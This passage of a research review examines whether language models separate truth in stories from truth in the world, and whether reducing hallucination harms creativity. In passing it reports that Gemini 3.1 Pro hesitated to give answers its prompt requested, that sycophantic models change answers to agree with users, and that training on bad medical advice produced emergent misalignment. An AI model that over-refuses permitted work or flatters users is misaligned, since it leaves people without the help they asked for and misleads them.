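Definitions, facts and plots may have more in common with each other than with logic because a model can recall all three from its training text, but has to work out whether a conclusion follows. The specific directions are harder to interpret because a language model wrote most of the statements. A direction that works only for fiction could reflect a pattern in how the model that wrote them makes up false plot details.

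Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's output, this time in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They pushed the model's activity along one direction at a time, gave it 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average (0.05 in its logarithm), while the shared direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07 in its logarithm).

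These effects are small, and the shared direction may have done harm simply because the researchers extracted it partly from cases of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The average for specific directions combines many kinds of truth, so it doesn't show the effect of the fictional one alone. If pushing a model along a direction for plots improved its answers about real people, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism.

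For the question of storytelling, the study's main gap is that Ying and colleagues label "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true and never compare this with the sentence's falsity in the world. The false fictional statements are not true of the world either, so the probe only had to separate Tolkien's plot from errors about it, not from history. A direction that tracks whether a statement agrees with the training text, like the truth signal in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, would pass the test without distinguishing truth in a story from truth in the world.

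### Bikini Bottom and places nobody has heard of

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* labels statements about fiction as neither true nor false. This includes "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean," which is correct about a cartoon. Statements about newly invented names, such as the city of Norminsk, get the same label. The study tests 21 models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

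In the test of internal activity, researchers moved the fictional or the invented statements into the "true" group, retrained the probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. Losses were typically below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. This result is reassuring about real truths but is weak evidence about fictional ones. Retraining a probe to accept more statements as true is unlikely to make it reject those it already accepted, and the count leaves out how the probe classified the statements about Bikini Bottom.

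The other test put 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt and then asked whether a statement that is true in the real world was true, false or neither. Models stopped accepting far more truths in this test. For cities, the median model stopped accepting 27% of the truths it had previously accepted when the prompt contained fictional statements, and just over half when it contained statements about invented places. For the meanings of words, the figures were 34% with fictional statements and 49% or 67% with invented words, depending on how the researchers had built the words.

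The two tests disturb different things, so the large gap between them does not show that models contain knowledge that is missing from their answers. Retraining a probe changes the researchers' instrument, not the model, while a prompt changes the model's input. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar names is more informative. It resembles Sutradhar and Roger's result, in which a small model still recognised Hogwarts as fictional after training that made it accept invented rivers. A model's treatment of well-known fictions therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it will treat a new story.

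### Truth that depends on the text

Anna's story is new to the model, so the model can only learn what is true in it from the text. Schouten and colleagues tested probes on statements of this type. In one example, the model reads that it is looking at a picture correctly described as showing four children playing in water. It then reads the statement "The children are wet", which it can't determine to be true or false from its weights alone.

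The probes generally responded to such premises, and moving a premise's activity along the truth direction tended to shift the statement that depended on it. A direction associated with truth therefore helps a model reason from what a text has established. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) reports that Bao and colleagues (2025) also found that probes trained on plain facts carried over to questions answered from a given passage. These results suggest that the two kinds of truth share some of the same internal mechanisms. But Schouten and colleagues' probes also responded to premises unrelated to the statement, so their readings did not reflect only what followed from the text.

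*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained probes to detect whether a passage is supported by its source document, which is closer to truth in the story than to truth in the world. On summaries of news articles, a probe of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. On a set of artificial contradictions, the best scores were 0.70 for the same model and 0.84 for the larger Gemma 2 27B, so a high score on news does not guarantee that a probe will detect contradictions within a story.

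Adarsh and colleagues measured how far a preceding text moves the truth direction. For each statement, they subtracted the model's activity just before a false response from its activity just before a true one. They did this with and without a relevant text and calculated the angle between the two results. One of their datasets has 1,736 statements about films, with synopses averaging 458 words.

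In all four models, the two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Texts that contradicted the model's stored knowledge produced larger angles than texts that agreed with it. This suggests that a probe trained on bare facts will be least reliable on stories that depart from those facts, such as the example of Anna's tower.

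Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two probes was a mediocre guide to whether one would work on the other's statements. They could predict transfer almost perfectly with a measure that gave more weight to the directions in which activity varies most. Activity in a large model has thousands of dimensions but hardly varies along most of them, so two probes can point in very different directions and still sort statements in much the same way.

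### Where truth directions break down

A storyteller has to make inferences as well as judge isolated facts, even to name Anna's river. Poulis and colleagues tested how well probes work when a judgement takes several steps, though their examples involved cities and sums rather than stories.

A probe trained on simple statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B also worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and". It failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Even a probe trained on similar statements with lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model represented at least some of the information, but in a different direction. Probes did poorly on sums with three operations even when they were trained on such sums.

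The results also depended on the layer. Simple facts became readable in the early to middle layers, while arithmetic and longer counting tasks became readable much later. A researcher who looked at a single layer could miss one kind of truth and conclude that the model did not represent it.

Even adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made a probe's fitted direction almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of the statements, and Poulis and colleagues note that both studies found probes more fragile than earlier work had suggested. A probe may therefore fail on a story because of the story's length, its wording or the inference it requires. Researchers would need to rule these out before concluding that the model represents truth in fiction differently from truth in the world.

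### After a conversation and after a story

Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a conversation about consciousness reversed a model's factuality reading, first took steps to keep their probe from measuring the expected answer instead of the truth. They gave Gemma 3 27B a short conversation in which a user says it is opposite day and the model answers two sample questions wrongly. After this conversation, a probe trained on ordinary questions scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe had evidently learned something close to "the answer I should give", so they retrained it with opposite-day examples included and used the retrained probe in the main experiments.

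The probe read the model's activity at the word "Yes" or "No" in its answer. For each question, the researchers subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the differences. A positive total means the probe still scores true answers higher overall, and a negative total means it now scores false answers higher.

The reversal was not limited to consciousness. The total also became negative for questions about chakras after a conversation in which the model praised their spiritual power and finally described itself as a god, while general questions again mostly kept their positive total. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

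| Questions | With no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Some changes reversed quickly. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. After the chakras conversation, an extra exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the readings partway back. The speed of these reversals fits Lampinen and colleagues' conclusion that the model was playing a role and had not fundamentally changed what it knew.

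They then tested stories by having a user ask for one and including a story written by another model in the model's reply. A tale about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings. A tale about a language model that gains consciousness and shares the tested model's name changed them somewhat more, but much less than the conversations had.

The readings stayed the same after two stories, both openly science fiction. This may mean that an explicit story doesn't change a model's factual judgements, which would be a form of separation between fiction and fact, but two stories are too few to establish it. The readings could also have stayed the same simply because the story was over. A question put to a chatbot after it has finished a story is normally about the real world, whereas "Do you experience qualia?" asked in the middle of a role-play may be addressed to the character.

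Lampinen and colleagues can't tell from their readings whether the activity they measured affects the model's answers, because they took the readings after each answer had begun. In a separate test, they changed the activity before the answer. The same change made the model more likely to say "yes" about chakras in a fresh conversation but less likely to do so after the role-play. So even if a direction influences answers, its effect can depend on what the model has just read.

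### Historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether a model that plays Darwin represents Darwin's false beliefs as true. They used ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each, they wrote falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, and others on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Both groups are false in the world, so any difference in how the model represents them comes from the role.

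The researchers used several methods to give Llama 3.3 70B a character. The simplest were a prompt describing the character and a set of biographical questions and answers. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character. In a more extensive method, they wrote a short description of the character's voice and outlook, trained the model to prefer responses that fit it, and then trained it on self-descriptions written in character. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on bad medical advice. This copy showed emergent misalignment, meaning that a small share of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful in ways the training had not covered.

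Because training can shift all of a probe's scores, the researchers put them on a common scale. If m_F is a model's average score for false statements and m_T its average for true ones, a statement with score s gets the value

c = (s − m_F)/(m_T − m_F).

An average falsehood then scores 0 and an average truth scores 1. The lift is how much training raises c for the falsehoods of interest. The researchers also adapted Slocum and colleagues' tests of whether a model defends a claim and reasons from it.

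| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Lift | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model played the character convincingly but rarely stood by the character's mistakes, often retracting a false claim while still speaking as the character. Similarly, a good author can write a character who believes in the aether without believing in it themselves.

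The ranking of the two stronger methods is less certain than it appears in the table. The 0.28 for emergent misalignment comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them, while the 0.124 for deep character training comes from outdated science and similar beliefs. Elsewhere, Sturgeon and colleagues describe the 0.124 as the difference between believed and rejected falsehoods in layer 30, and give 0.201 for the same difference in layer 56, where they measured the 0.28. They chose layer 56 because a probe trained on plain text did no better than guessing on chat messages at layer 30. The gap between the two methods may therefore be smaller than it looks. The deeply trained characters also defended their claims slightly more often despite the lower lift, so the probe reading alone isn't enough to predict how committed a model will seem.

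After fine-tuning, falsehoods that the characters believed averaged 0.43 on the scale. If training raised them by only 0.05, they must have averaged about 0.38 before fine-tuning. A probe that measured truth alone should have put them near 0. Perhaps the probe partly measures how plausible a claim sounds, or how often it was asserted in old books. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence.

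Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate what a character would believe from what the character would reject. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. This is perhaps the closest any existing result comes to showing separate directions for truth in a role and truth in the world. But the right angle alone is weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always at right angles, and because Ying and colleagues found that the angle between probes is a poor guide to whether they do the same job. The case would be stronger if each probe also failed at the other's task.

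### Whether the two studies conflict

A conversation reversed Gemma's factuality reading, while playing Darwin hardly moved Llama's. These results seem to conflict, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Source of the role | A conversation of several turns | A prompt, biographical examples or further training |
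| What the probe judged | Answers about the conversation's own topic | False beliefs from a character's era |
| Where it took the reading | At "Yes" or "No" in the model's answer | At the end of a statement in the user's message |
| What counted as change | True answers no longer score above false ones | Falsehoods move towards the average for truths |

The difference probably isn't explained by who makes the statement, because the results barely changed when Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their measurements with the statements in the model's own turn. Questions addressed to the character, such as the one about qualia, can't explain all of it either, because general claims about chakras also reversed.

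The content of the preceding text is a better explanation. By the end of the chakras conversation, the model had asserted and elaborated claims about the subject it was tested on. The examples that made Llama take on the role of a historical figure were about the figure's life, not the aether. In both studies, the model's representation of subjects outside the role-play changed little. On this reading, the results are compatible because taking on a character changes little by itself, but arguing for particular claims in that character changes how the model represents them. Nobody has tested this by having Llama defend the aether as Darwin for several turns and then repeating the measurement.

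The expected answer may also help explain the reversed readings. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe to ignore opposite day, but the expected answer can also differ from the true one in role-play, and a probe can fail on a kind of pretence that its training did not include. If that happened here, the probe's direction tracked what was true for the character, which usually matches what is true in the world because assistants usually answer as themselves.

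## Whether greater accuracy makes a model a worse storyteller

Some researchers suspect that reducing a model's hallucinations also makes it less imaginative. They may mean that false statements resemble stories, that one setting raises both invention and error, or that no training can improve both accuracy and storytelling. Developers would have to choose between the two only if the last were true. If one setting controls both, developers can lower it for factual questions and raise it for fiction. A resemblance between false statements and stories might have no practical consequences.

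### False statements that read like stories

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, defended hallucinations as a by-product of something useful. They argued that models, like people, often fill gaps in their information with a coherent story. They preferred the word "confabulation" to "hallucination", by analogy with patients who fill gaps in this way.

To test the idea, they measured how story-like 43,842 conversational replies were. They trained a classifier on Reddit texts that experts had labelled as stories or not, and used the probability it gave to "story" as each reply's narrativity score. The replies came from three collections of conversations, and each was labelled as containing a hallucination or not.

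| Average narrativity | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies scored highest in all three. Sui and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts from a reply's narrativity, x, the probability that it contains a hallucination:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(0.368 + 0.631x))).

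The coefficient of 0.631 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect is small. The formula gives a probability of 59% for a reply with a score of 0 and 73% for one with a score of 1. The probability rises only from 66.7% at FaithDial's average score for truthful replies to 68.1% at its average for hallucinated ones.

Even this difference is hard to interpret. People, not models, wrote all 21,445 FaithDial replies, which make up almost half of the total. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT produced the hallucinations, the gap between the averages is only 0.017. FaithDial's truthful category also includes replies that its annotators labelled "generic" or "uncooperative", which are neither false nor much like a story because they tell the user nothing.

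Sui and colleagues also compared hallucinated replies with versions that annotators had rewritten to stick to a source. Such rewriting removes details, which would make a reply less like a story even if the details were true. All the texts were short turns in a conversation, so the study did not compare, for example, a false encyclopedia entry with a true one. Its models date from 2023 or earlier, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Even if hallucinated replies strongly resembled stories, that would not show whether a more accurate model tells worse stories, because a true account of a battle is also a narrative.

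### Answering questions about things that do not exist

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe a different kind of resemblance. They asked one model to make up a concept in a subject such as physics, write a multiple-choice question about it as though it were real, and mark one of four answers as correct. Another model then answered the question in a fresh session. Thirteen models wrote 8,840 questions on 17 subjects.

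None of the questions had a real answer, so a model could only agree or disagree with the model that wrote the question. On average, the models agreed 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the first model wrote a textbook paragraph about its concept before writing the question, agreement rose to 86%, even though the second model never saw the paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. Always choosing the longest answer raised agreement, but not enough to explain the results.

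The models seem to have learned similar patterns for what an invented textbook would contain. Zhou and colleagues found similar agreement in models' answers to questions about imagined short stories. The same learned patterns may therefore help a model invent both plots and facts.

They also asked the models directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, and the models often recognised that it was made up. The models were much less likely to choose an extra quiz answer stating that the concept did not exist. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models often can't apply what they recognise to another task.

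The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the direct question came with a paragraph. In the main experiment, the instructions required a letter from A to D, so a model that answered may simply have been following instructions. A person who knows that unicorns don't exist can still answer a quiz question about a unicorn's horn. The models were from 2024 and earlier, and some did refuse to answer. Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of the questions written without a paragraph and 87% of those written with one.

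### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

A model can give a false answer because it never stored the fact or because it failed to use a fact it had stored. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separated these cases by comparing two ways of asking about a fact. A model might fail to answer "What is the capital of France?" but still correctly accept Paris and reject London.

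Researchers invented 25 facts in each of six fields, such as medicine and politics. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences for each fact, and repeatedly tested whether the models could produce the right answer and whether they could judge a proposed one. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. For a while, a model could reliably confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but hardly ever name it.

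Further training on unrelated facts had the opposite effect. The ability to produce the answer collapsed, while the ability to judge it declined more slowly and then levelled off. A model that now invented a cure might therefore still reject it when asked whether it was correct.

A weak memory may be enough for judging but not for naming, because judging requires only a yes or a no, while naming requires the right word out of a whole vocabulary. The gap therefore does not always mean that a model is failing to use information it has learned well. Davidson and colleagues compare this with people who can pick a name from a list but can't recall it. They scored judgements so that a model that accepted everything would get 50%, so a tendency to say yes can't alone explain high scores.

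Judging also has a weakness. After being retrained on a different cure for the same disease, models began to name the new cure but accepted both as correct. A reader can accept both cures if they belong to different stories, but these models had no stories to assign them to and were not told in the new sentences that the old cure was wrong.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in two larger commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested on American share-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least documented events, the models could neither give nor judge an answer. For events with somewhat more coverage, they could judge an answer but not give one, and for events with a great deal of coverage they could do both. They could never fully do both for lottery numbers, which few people write about.

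These results suggest ways to prevent false answers that would not make a model less inventive. If a model can detect its mistake, developers can have it check an answer before giving it. If it has no stored answer, it can look the fact up or report that it has no answer. The model doesn't need these precautions when it writes fiction, such as a story in which Hoibalbali cures a princess.

### One setting for variety and error

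Developers can make a model's output more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how often it chooses less likely words. If z is the score a model gives to a word and T is the temperature, the word's probability is

p = e^(z/T) / (the sum of e^(z/T) over all words).

Suppose that only three words are possible, with scores of 3, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
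|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

If a model is choosing among three words to answer "Which river runs through Rome?" and only the most likely is right, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the error rate from 2% to 37%. If it is choosing a name for Anna's brother, which the story has not yet given, all three words may be equally good. The same change then makes the stories more varied without introducing errors.

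*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model that is uncertain because it lacks knowledge and one that is uncertain because several continuations are acceptable. Varied output reduces correctness only in the first case. The paper adds that a model has no explicit way to tell the two cases apart, so a fixed high temperature raises both creativity and hallucination. But a request for a story strongly suggests the second case, and a developer can raise the temperature for such requests.

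A measure of creativity can easily depend on accuracy by definition, as an experiment on trivia shows. *Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) defined creativity as the number of different correct answers a model gave to the same question, and hallucination as the share of its answers that were wrong. It used questions with at least three accepted answers and sampled 50 answers to each from different layers of four Llama models. For example, a question might ask for a river that rises in the Alps. If 40 of a model's 50 answers are correct, and those 40 name only the Rhine, the Rhône and the Po, the model scores 3 for creativity and 20% for hallucination.

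When He and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 3 8B from 0.6 to 1.0, its creativity and hallucination scores both rose. This is unsurprising, because wider sampling produces more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones. The two scores can't keep rising together at every temperature, because a model that gave only wrong answers would score 0 for creativity. The study did not test stories, where a model can choose among many names for a character without making a mistake.

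He and colleagues also report that larger models scored higher on both measures, and that the last layer did not always have the best balance between them. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, the fourth layer had the best combined score at every temperature they tried. So even on these measures, how much error comes with a given amount of variety depends on which layer the answer comes from.

### Creative connections that have to be true

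Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with CREATE, a benchmark of 931 questions about how people, genes or medicines are connected. One question is how the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar is connected to a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A model can answer that he studied at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the mathematician Terence Tao, a member of the academy, works. This connection is weak because the university has educated so many people.

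Each connection gets a quality score, f, from 1 to 5 according to its least specific link, or 0 if any link is false. To reward variety, the benchmark multiplies this by the connection's distance, d, from the most similar one already counted. The total, called creative utility, is

s = f₁ + γf₂d₂ + γ²f₃d₃ + …,

where γ is at most 1 and reduces the value of later items in a long list. With γ = 1, a first connection of quality 4 and a second of quality 3 at a distance of 0.5 would score 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. If the second turned out to be false, the total would be 4.

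GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026, was the newest model in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score of the leading models, partly because caution made it less productive. It hesitated to give answers that might be false, even though the prompt had asked for them. Claude Opus 4.7 also did badly, but Wadhwa and colleagues attribute that to its thinking too briefly, not to caution.

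They then varied how much of a connection had to be true for it to count. Every model's creative utility fell as the standard rose, which they describe as a trade-off between factuality and utility. Utility could not have risen, however, because they applied each standard to the same answers, and a stricter standard can only remove connections from a list. If the removed connections were put back at the end of the shorter list, in its best order, the total would rise or stay the same. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if developers made a model more accurate, because the model would then give different answers.

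The language model used to judge whether links were true was also too strict. One of the researchers checked 346 links and found that about half of those the model had labelled false were true. Many of the errors involved little-known people and things, which an original connection might well include. Some of the apparent drawback of greater accuracy therefore came from obscure but true links being labelled false.

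The two models that produced the most interesting connections also produced the most interesting true ones. When false connections counted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led, followed by GPT-5.5 and, close behind, the open model gpt-oss-120b. When every link had to be true, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were still the best, while the open models fell far behind.

CREATE measures a kind of creativity that depends on factual knowledge. A connection that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome would score 0, though it might be the best idea in Anna's story. Because CREATE and the trivia experiment both count invention as an error, neither can show that greater accuracy makes a model a worse storyteller.

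### A formula for the trade-off

Mohsin and colleagues go beyond settings and measures to claim that the conflict is fundamental. They express it as

A + αC = κ,

where A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is a positive number that weights creativity against accuracy, and κ is the model's total capacity. If κ is fixed, any increase in C requires a decrease in A that is α times as large. They conclude that a single model that tries to do everything will be too cautious for creative work and too unreliable for factual work.

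The conclusion follows from the equation, but Mohsin and colleagues assume the equation rather than derive it from how models work. The equation requires that accuracy and creativity draw on the same limited resource and that every model use all of it. The second requirement is especially doubtful, because a limit on capacity would normally mean that A + αC is at most κ. If α is 1 and κ is 1.2, a model with an accuracy of 0.6 and a creativity of 0.4 could improve to 0.65 and 0.5 and still be within its limit.

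Mohsin and colleagues also use the weight α in two incompatible ways. In the equation, it is the rate at which a model must give up accuracy for creativity. But they also say that α is low for medical advice and high for fiction, which makes it a measure of what the user wants. Wanting a more imaginative story does not change how much accuracy a model would have to give up to write one.

They also argue that improvisation requires hallucination. To write anything new, a model has to give some probability to text that was not in its training data, and such text may be false. But new text can also be true, such as a correct sum of two long numbers that nobody has added before. And a false sentence in a story isn't a hallucination.

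The paper's mathematical proofs concern a different claim, that every model must sometimes be wrong. One proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions, and defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the output of the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, but this doesn't imply that a model with fewer errors produces worse stories.

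Competition for space in a model's weights is a more plausible source of conflict. Facts such as the birthdays of millions of people follow no pattern, so a model has to store each one separately, and its weights have limited capacity. A small model that memorised more birthdays might have less room for what it learns from novels. Roland and So's experiment with BERT is consistent with this, since replacing a quarter of an encyclopedia with novels slightly worsened predictions on Wikipedia. But a larger model has more room for both, so any loss would depend on the model's size and training.

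### How methods against hallucination affect creative work

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., December 2025) tested three common ways to reduce hallucination. The researchers had expected all three to suppress creativity.

- In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them and revises the draft.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers, or DoLa, subtracts the predictions of an early layer from those of a later one, which favours words that gain support as the model processes the text.
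- Retrieval-augmented generation looks up relevant documents and adds them to the context.

The researchers applied these methods to programming problems and to stories that had to satisfy between 7 and 39 instructions. They distinguished divergent creativity, which is variety or novelty, from convergent creativity, which is meeting the task's requirements. For code, the divergent score was the share of a program's techniques that human solutions had not used. For stories, it measured how rarely sequences of two to four words were repeated. A story's convergent score was its coherence multiplied by the share of instructions it followed. Another language model judged both.

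| Method | Divergent creativity, code | Divergent creativity, stories | Convergent creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Mostly higher, by up to 12.5% | 2–8% higher | Little change |
| DoLa | Mostly 0.5–2.5% lower | 2–8% lower | Little change |
| Retrieval | Between 5% lower and 3% higher | Not tested | Little change (code only) |

The methods had opposite effects on variety, so reducing hallucination does not by itself determine whether creativity rises or falls. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that writing questions leads the model to explore more possibilities, though they did not test this explanation. Retrieval may have had little effect because the tutorials it found were often irrelevant to the problems.

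The convergent score for stories comes closest to measuring narrative competence, because it is higher for stories that are coherent and include the required elements. It barely changed under either method tested on stories. Variety of wording is a much poorer measure, since a story can avoid repetition and still have a dull plot or contradict earlier events.

The study did not measure hallucination, so its results don't show whether Chain of Verification made these models more accurate as well as more varied. The models were also fairly small, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters in the story tests.

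In a further experiment, Banerjee and colleagues found that the layers whose activity best predicted a novel program were often early ones. DoLa subtracts an early layer's predictions, which may explain why it reduced variety. When the researchers strengthened the layers most associated with novelty and weakened those least associated with it, variety increased without a loss of convergent creativity. Since originality and success at the task can change separately, a loss of variety may not mean that a model has lost the ability to tell a story.

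### Training for accuracy and writing together

The most direct evidence that the trade-off is avoidable comes from training one model to improve at both accuracy and storytelling. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to do this with several small Qwen models. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, the hallucination rate on a question-answering test fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, and the score on a creative-writing test rose from 16.95% to 27.54%.

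HARPO uses a second language model as a judge. The judge marks any part of an answer that a supplied source does not support and compares the writing quality with that of a reference answer. If a tenth of an answer is unsupported, its reward is −0.1, however well written it is. An answer with no unsupported parts gets a reward of 1 plus a reward for its writing.

The training also changes its mix of tasks over time. If T is the total number of training steps, the share of creative-writing tasks at step t is

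r(t) = 0.9 cos(πt/2T) + 0.05.

The share of creative writing in training starts at 95% and falls smoothly to 5%. Yu and colleagues keep some until the end so that the model does not lose the skill while it learns to stick to its sources.

The figures are encouraging but less reliable than they look. The judge that rewarded the model during training also measured its final hallucination rate, so the model may have learned to make mistakes that this judge overlooks. On a separate set labelled by people, the judge missed 35% of the hallucinated answers to questions. Its training data also came from Arena-Hard-v2.0, the benchmark that supplied the creative-writing test, so the rewards may have favoured that test. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

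A simpler method adds the two rewards together without requiring a supported answer first. Compared with HARPO, it had a slightly lower hallucination rate on the question-answering test and a higher creative-writing score, but it hallucinated more in summaries. HARPO's special reward was therefore not needed to do well on the two measures in its headline result. This gives some support for combining the two aims, since even a plain sum of rewards did not force a trade-off between them.

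However, HARPO measures hallucination by whether an answer is faithful to the context, not by what facts the model has stored. An answer can be faithful to a source that is wrong, and a model can learn to follow documents closely without learning any new facts. The experiment suggests that a small model can become more faithful to its sources and a better writer at the same time. It does not show how learning more facts in training would affect the model's stories, or whether higher scores for creative writing mean that the plots are coherent.

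## Tests that could separate the two capacities

In many experiments on language models, changing the model affects one test score more than another. Neuropsychologists have long argued about what such a pattern proves, because they also have to infer how many abilities lie behind a patient's two test scores.

### One resource that looks like two

In *Double Dissociation* (2010), Davies repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice of a patient who can still read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so a patient whose reading declines loses them first. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. Shallice calls a result of this kind a resource artefact.

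The same thing could happen in a language model. Suppose a model uses a single resource to answer questions about the world and questions about stories, and researchers destroy part of it. The scores below are invented.

| Resource left | Factual questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95 | 95 |
| 60% | 90 | 60 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 |

With 60% of the resource left, the model loses 5 points on facts and 35 on stories. A researcher who saw only the first two rows might report a single dissociation, although the story questions just need more of the resource. This could also explain why switching off narrative features harmed story tasks more than a science quiz.

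With 20% of the resource left, the model does better on stories than on facts, because factual answers hold up until the damage is severe and then collapse, while story answers decline steadily. The less damaged model does better on facts, so the two models together look like a double dissociation even though both abilities depend on the same resource.

Shallice's solution is to compare the two damaged models on the same task, instead of comparing two tasks in the same model. The less damaged model scores higher on both tasks, as it must if both scores rise with the resource. Evidence against a single resource would require one model to have the higher story score and the other to have the higher factual score.

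Suppose the story score and the factual score both depend on a single resource, and neither score ever falls when the resource grows. A change that raises the story score must then have increased the resource, so it can't have lowered the factual score. If a change raises the story score from 60 to 70 and lowers the factual score from 90 to 80, no single resource of this kind can explain it.

The crossing also has to be larger than chance would produce. The AllSpark Team's training nearly doubled accuracy on fictional documents and lowered factual recall by half a point, but that drop may be noise.

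### What a crossing leaves open

The argument fails if one of the scores falls as the resource grows. For example, a single setting might control how readily a model follows its context instead of its memory. Increasing it could improve answers about Anna's story and worsen answers about Paris, producing a crossing from only one cause.

Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, explain how a pattern called a reversed association deals with this case. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, had argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations, and then proposed the reversed association. It combines a crossing with another change that moves both scores in the same direction. Suppose that turning the setting up takes a model's story score from 60 to 70 and its factual score from 70 to 60, while a larger model scores 75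 on both. Changing the setting could not produce the larger model's scores, because it always lowers one score when it raises the other. At least two things must therefore differ among these models.

Two things can differ without being separate capacities. Kadlec and van Rooij show that a reversed association can arise even when both tasks use both processes, and even when one process depends on the other. In *State-Trace Analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) trained small neural networks to predict the next item in two kinds of sequence, then plotted how well the networks had learned one kind against how well they had learned the other. If a single process underlies both scores, all the points should lie on one rising curve. Networks that differed only in how fast they learned gave two curves, although there is no reason to credit the faster learners with an extra system. Researchers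 could likewise mistake the effect of training settings for a second capacity if they compare two language models that differ in those settings as well as in their training text.

Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (reissued 2022), found them in a network with a single mechanism. They attribute these results to the tails of a bell curve, since if many networks are damaged, a few will happen to do unusually badly on one task. A researcher who damages a language model in a hundred ways should therefore report all hundred results rather than only the two that look most like opposites.

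Davies takes another example from Shallice, of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each can see something that the other can't, but the brain doesn't have a separate system for each part of the field. Similarly, a model trained on more text about Peru and one trained on more text about France will show a crossing on questions about the two countries. Roland and So's paired models showed a crossing, with a gain on novels and a small loss on Wikipedia, but replacing a quarter of an encyclopedia with legal documents might have had a similar effect. To be evidence of two capacities, a crossing between stories and facts should be larger than a crossing between two sets of facts.

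Davies concludes that double dissociations never prove that two systems are separate. Like other evidence, they add support to whichever theory explains them best.

### Scores that rise together

Other researchers compare many models without changing them. If the models that do best on stories also do best on facts, the two scores may have a common source.

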